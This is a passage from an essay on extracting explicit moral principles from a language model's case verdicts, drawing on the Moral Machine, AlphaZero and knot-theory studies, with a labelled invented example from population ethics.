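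In their published comments, the grandmasters explain particular moves, such as which squares the queen protects, and call the ideas clever or unnatural. The general descriptions are by Schut and colleagues, who summarize this concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, and warn that their wording may not capture it. The player who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. So the player may have learned a skill, but the experiment didn't produce a theory that others could read and apply. A philosopher who studied hundreds of a model's verdicts might similarly learn to predict the next one without being able to say how.

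### Repairing a readable theory

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, produced a theory in words and numbers. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where people made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. They studied the 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians.

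Their first theory gave each type of character, such as a girl or a dog, its own numerical value and added up the values on each side. It also had penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing the road illegally. The theory predicted 75.6% of choices. A neural network with over 3,000 adjustable numbers predicted 76.8%, so it must have picked up something the theory missed, but nobody could tell what that was by looking at the network.

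The obvious way to improve the theory would be to look at the dilemmas where it was furthest from people's answers. The trouble is that answers contain noise. Write $y$ for the recorded answer, $f$ for people's true tendency, $g$ for the theory's prediction and $\sigma^2$ for the amount of noise. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-g)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f-g)^2\right] + \sigma^2$$

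Only the first term on the right reflects faults in the theory. In a very large dataset, the biggest errors come mostly from the second term. The largest error was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The theory had predicted 11.5%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4% figure was almost certainly a fault in the data.

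Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the network's predictions, which smooth out noise in the data. This helps only once there are enough data for the network's errors to be smaller than the noise. The largest disagreements were now over cases in which a human was crossing illegally in front of the car, an animal was crossing legally, and saving the human meant swerving. In one such case, the theory predicted that 70% of people would let the human die, the network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. The theory's penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving had added up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal.

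The researchers fixed this by adding a principle that people save humans over animals whatever the traffic signal. Over four rounds of repairs, they added principles about age and other differences between the groups, and then about combinations of these. The theory's accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points to 76.8%, the same as the network's. (Always predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma would give 80.4%.) The gain is small, but the repairs also led to specific predictions that the researchers could test on new people.

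One prediction was that people don't fully extend the principle about humans and animals to criminals. In a new experiment, participants chose to save a criminal over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they chose to save other people over a dog. Another prediction was that people are more forgiving of an illegal crossing when only children are involved, and three of the four expected differences appeared. The theory is therefore a good description of what people choose. Someone using Rawls's fourth test might still decide that a criminal's life deserves the same protection as anyone else's, and reject the participants' judgements about criminals.

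In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict from mug shots which defendants a court would jail. The face alone predicted a surprising amount. They then generated pairs of faces that differed in the algorithm's prediction and asked people to describe the difference. People noticed that some faces were better groomed, and later that some were fuller, and defendants with those features were less likely to go to jail. Once people had put the algorithm's pattern into words, they could object that grooming is a bad reason to keep someone out of jail.

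### From a successful prediction to a theorem

In mathematics, people can go further and prove that the pattern holds. Davies, Veličković and colleagues studied mathematical knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space, in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021). Some of the numbers that describe a knot, including one called the signature, come from algebra, and others come from geometry. The researchers suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds.

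In "Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI", researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric numbers. It was right 78% of the time, so the signature was linked to those numbers. The researchers then measured how much the network's output changed when each input changed slightly. Three inputs had the most effect, and a second network that used only those three did almost as well.

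The mathematicians combined these three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, and saw that the signature was roughly half of it. They conjectured that for every knot $K$ of the type they studied, the mismatch stays within a limit set by the knot's volume:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1 \text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Several large sets of knots supported this, but it was false. The researchers managed to construct counterexamples of a special form, added another geometric quantity to the limit and proved the corrected version. Ordinary test cases had not exposed the error, and the counterexamples came from people who understood the subject well enough to know where to look.

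Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University unconnected with the study, argues in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) that the network deserves little of the credit. He divides the knot project into 11 steps and counts only two that used machine learning. With so few inputs and millions of examples, ordinary statistics would probably have picked out the same three numbers. The slope alone also predicts the signature with 78% accuracy, so it contains everything useful that the network found.

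Davis thinks the network contributed much more to the paper's second result, which concerns the algebra of symmetry. The inputs were graphs with up to 362,880 points, far too large for anyone to develop a feel for. The network's predictions depended unusually heavily on certain connections in the graphs, which the mathematicians hadn't expected, and following this up led to a theorem. Davis still objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition", because the network only indicated which features seemed to matter. But that may be useful in philosophy, where people often disagree about which features of a case are relevant.

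### A combined procedure

Put together, these cases suggest a way to turn a model's verdicts into a theory:

1. Collect verdicts on many particular cases without mentioning any principles. Average them over both orders and several runs, and set aside the unstable ones.
2. Write down the simplest rule that seems to fit.
3. List the cases where the rule and the judge disagree, starting with those where the judge is most confident.
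4. Look for something these cases share, and name it.
5. Either change the rule or reject the verdicts. To reject them, look for an explanation of why the judge would get such cases wrong.
6. Construct new cases that might break the rule, and return to step 3 if any of them do.

Averaging in the first step reduces noise, as the neural network did in the Moral Machine study. Programs that infer principles from choices can help with the second and fourth steps. The fifth step is Rawls's fourth test, and people have to do it, because asking the judge whether its verdicts are mistaken would bring back the original problem.

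### An invented example from population ethics

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The verdicts below are made up to illustrate the procedure. A welfare of 0 means a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Case | Option A | Option B | Judge's probability for A | Total welfare, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 people at 50 | 100 people at 55 | 0.94 | 10,000 and 5,500 |
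| 2 | 100 people at 50 | 100 people at 50 and 100 more at 30 | 0.12 | 5,000 and 8,000 |
| 3 | 100 people at 50 | 1,000 people at 6 | 0.93 | 5,000 and 6,000 |
| 4 | 100 people at 50 | 10,000 people at 1 | 0.97 | 5,000 and 10,000 |
| 5 | 100 people at 60 | 120 people at 52 | 0.53 | 6,000 and 6,240 |

A simple first rule is to choose the option with more total welfare. (Choosing the higher average fails on cases 1 and 2.) The total rule disagrees with the judge on cases 3, 4 and 5. The judge is almost evenly split on case 5, so it isn't worth changing the rule to fit that case. In cases 3 and 4, the judge confidently rejects a large population with very low welfare.

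Somebody might therefore propose subtracting 5 from each person's welfare before adding up, so that an extra life counts in favour of an option only if that life's welfare is above 5. The scores in case 3 become 4,500 for A and 1,000 for B, and in case 4 they become 4,500 for A and −40,000 for B. The new rule matches all four confident verdicts. Subtracting any other number between about 1.1 and 30 would also match them, so the next questions should be about adding people at a welfare of 10 or 20, to narrow the range.

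The next step is to look for a case that breaks the rule. Suppose the choice is between adding 10 people at −10, whose lives are bad for them, and adding 1,000 people at 4, whose lives are slightly good. Under the rule, the first option scores 10 × (−15) = −150 and the second scores 1,000 × (−1) = −1,000, so adding the people who suffer is better. Suppose the judge strongly prefers adding the 1,000 people. Most people would probably agree with the judge, and this time the rule has to change.

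One repair is to count lives between 0 and 5 as zero and to subtract nothing from lives below 0. The scores are then −100 and 0, which fits the judge's verdict. But 1,000 people at 4 now score the same as the same 1,000 people at 1, although they are all better off at 4. This is clearly wrong, even without a model's verdict. Adding a clause that more welfare is better when the same people exist in both options would fix it, but then a group at 4 would tie with a different group at 2, which would tie with the first group at 1, even though the first group at 4 would beat the first group at 1. Some philosophers would accept this and say that the tied options are incomparable rather than equally good, while others would take it as a reason to start again.

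Another philosopher might keep the total rule and reject the verdicts in cases 3 and 4, on the grounds that people can't properly imagine 10,000 lives and the model learned from what people wrote. The experimenter could test this explanation by checking whether the model gives enough weight to numbers in cases where they obviously matter, such as how many people to rescue from a flood. If it does, the explanation looks weak, but if it doesn't, there is some reason to discount its verdicts about large populations.

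Two careful people could therefore start from the same verdicts and end with different theories, as critics of reflective equilibrium predict. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every condition in certain sets, though each condition looks very plausible. If a judge's verdicts support all the conditions in one of those sets, no consistent rule can fit all the verdicts, and anyone building a theory from them has to give something up.

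### No winning move, and no fresh eyes

A grandmaster who learns a bad idea from AlphaZero will lose games with it. Agrawal and colleagues could check their theory by asking new people, and Davies and colleagues could check theirs by finding a proof. In the invented example, new verdicts from the same judge would test only whether the rule describes that judge. Logic can still prove what follows from the rule, so anyone can confirm that subtracting 5 favours adding ten people who suffer. Deciding whether this consequence is unacceptable takes Rawls's other tests, such as whether informed people still accept the rule after open criticism, though people can all make the same mistake.

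A language model's training data also includes the existing theories. Philosophers and economists have already published the rule that subtracts a fixed amount, which they call critical-level utilitarianism, and the objection about adding people who suffer. A real model's verdicts might fit that theory because the theory is good or because the model learned its answers from discussions of it. Even a direct verdict may therefore fail Rawls's condition that the judge not apply a principle, and a model's introspection can't show whether it does.

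AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network. That is independent evidence that those concepts are useful for playing chess. When a language model's verdicts fit utilitarianism, this is much weaker evidence for utilitarianism, because the model learned from human writing.

Human philosophers have the same problem, since they also know the theories they are testing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is one reason some philosophers suggest using the general public's judgements about particular cases instead. For a language model, an experimenter can disguise familiar cases, for example by describing the populations as two plans for a settlement and changing the numbers. If changing only the description changes the verdicts, the model was probably recognising the textbook example.

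Experimenters could also adapt the novelty filter from the chess study, removing every verdict that a published theory already predicts and examining the confident, stable ones that remain. Some of these will reflect biases, such as a preference for the option with the longer description. If people can find a feature that explains the others, and still think it matters after arguing about it, they may have a principle that the model didn't simply copy from the literature.
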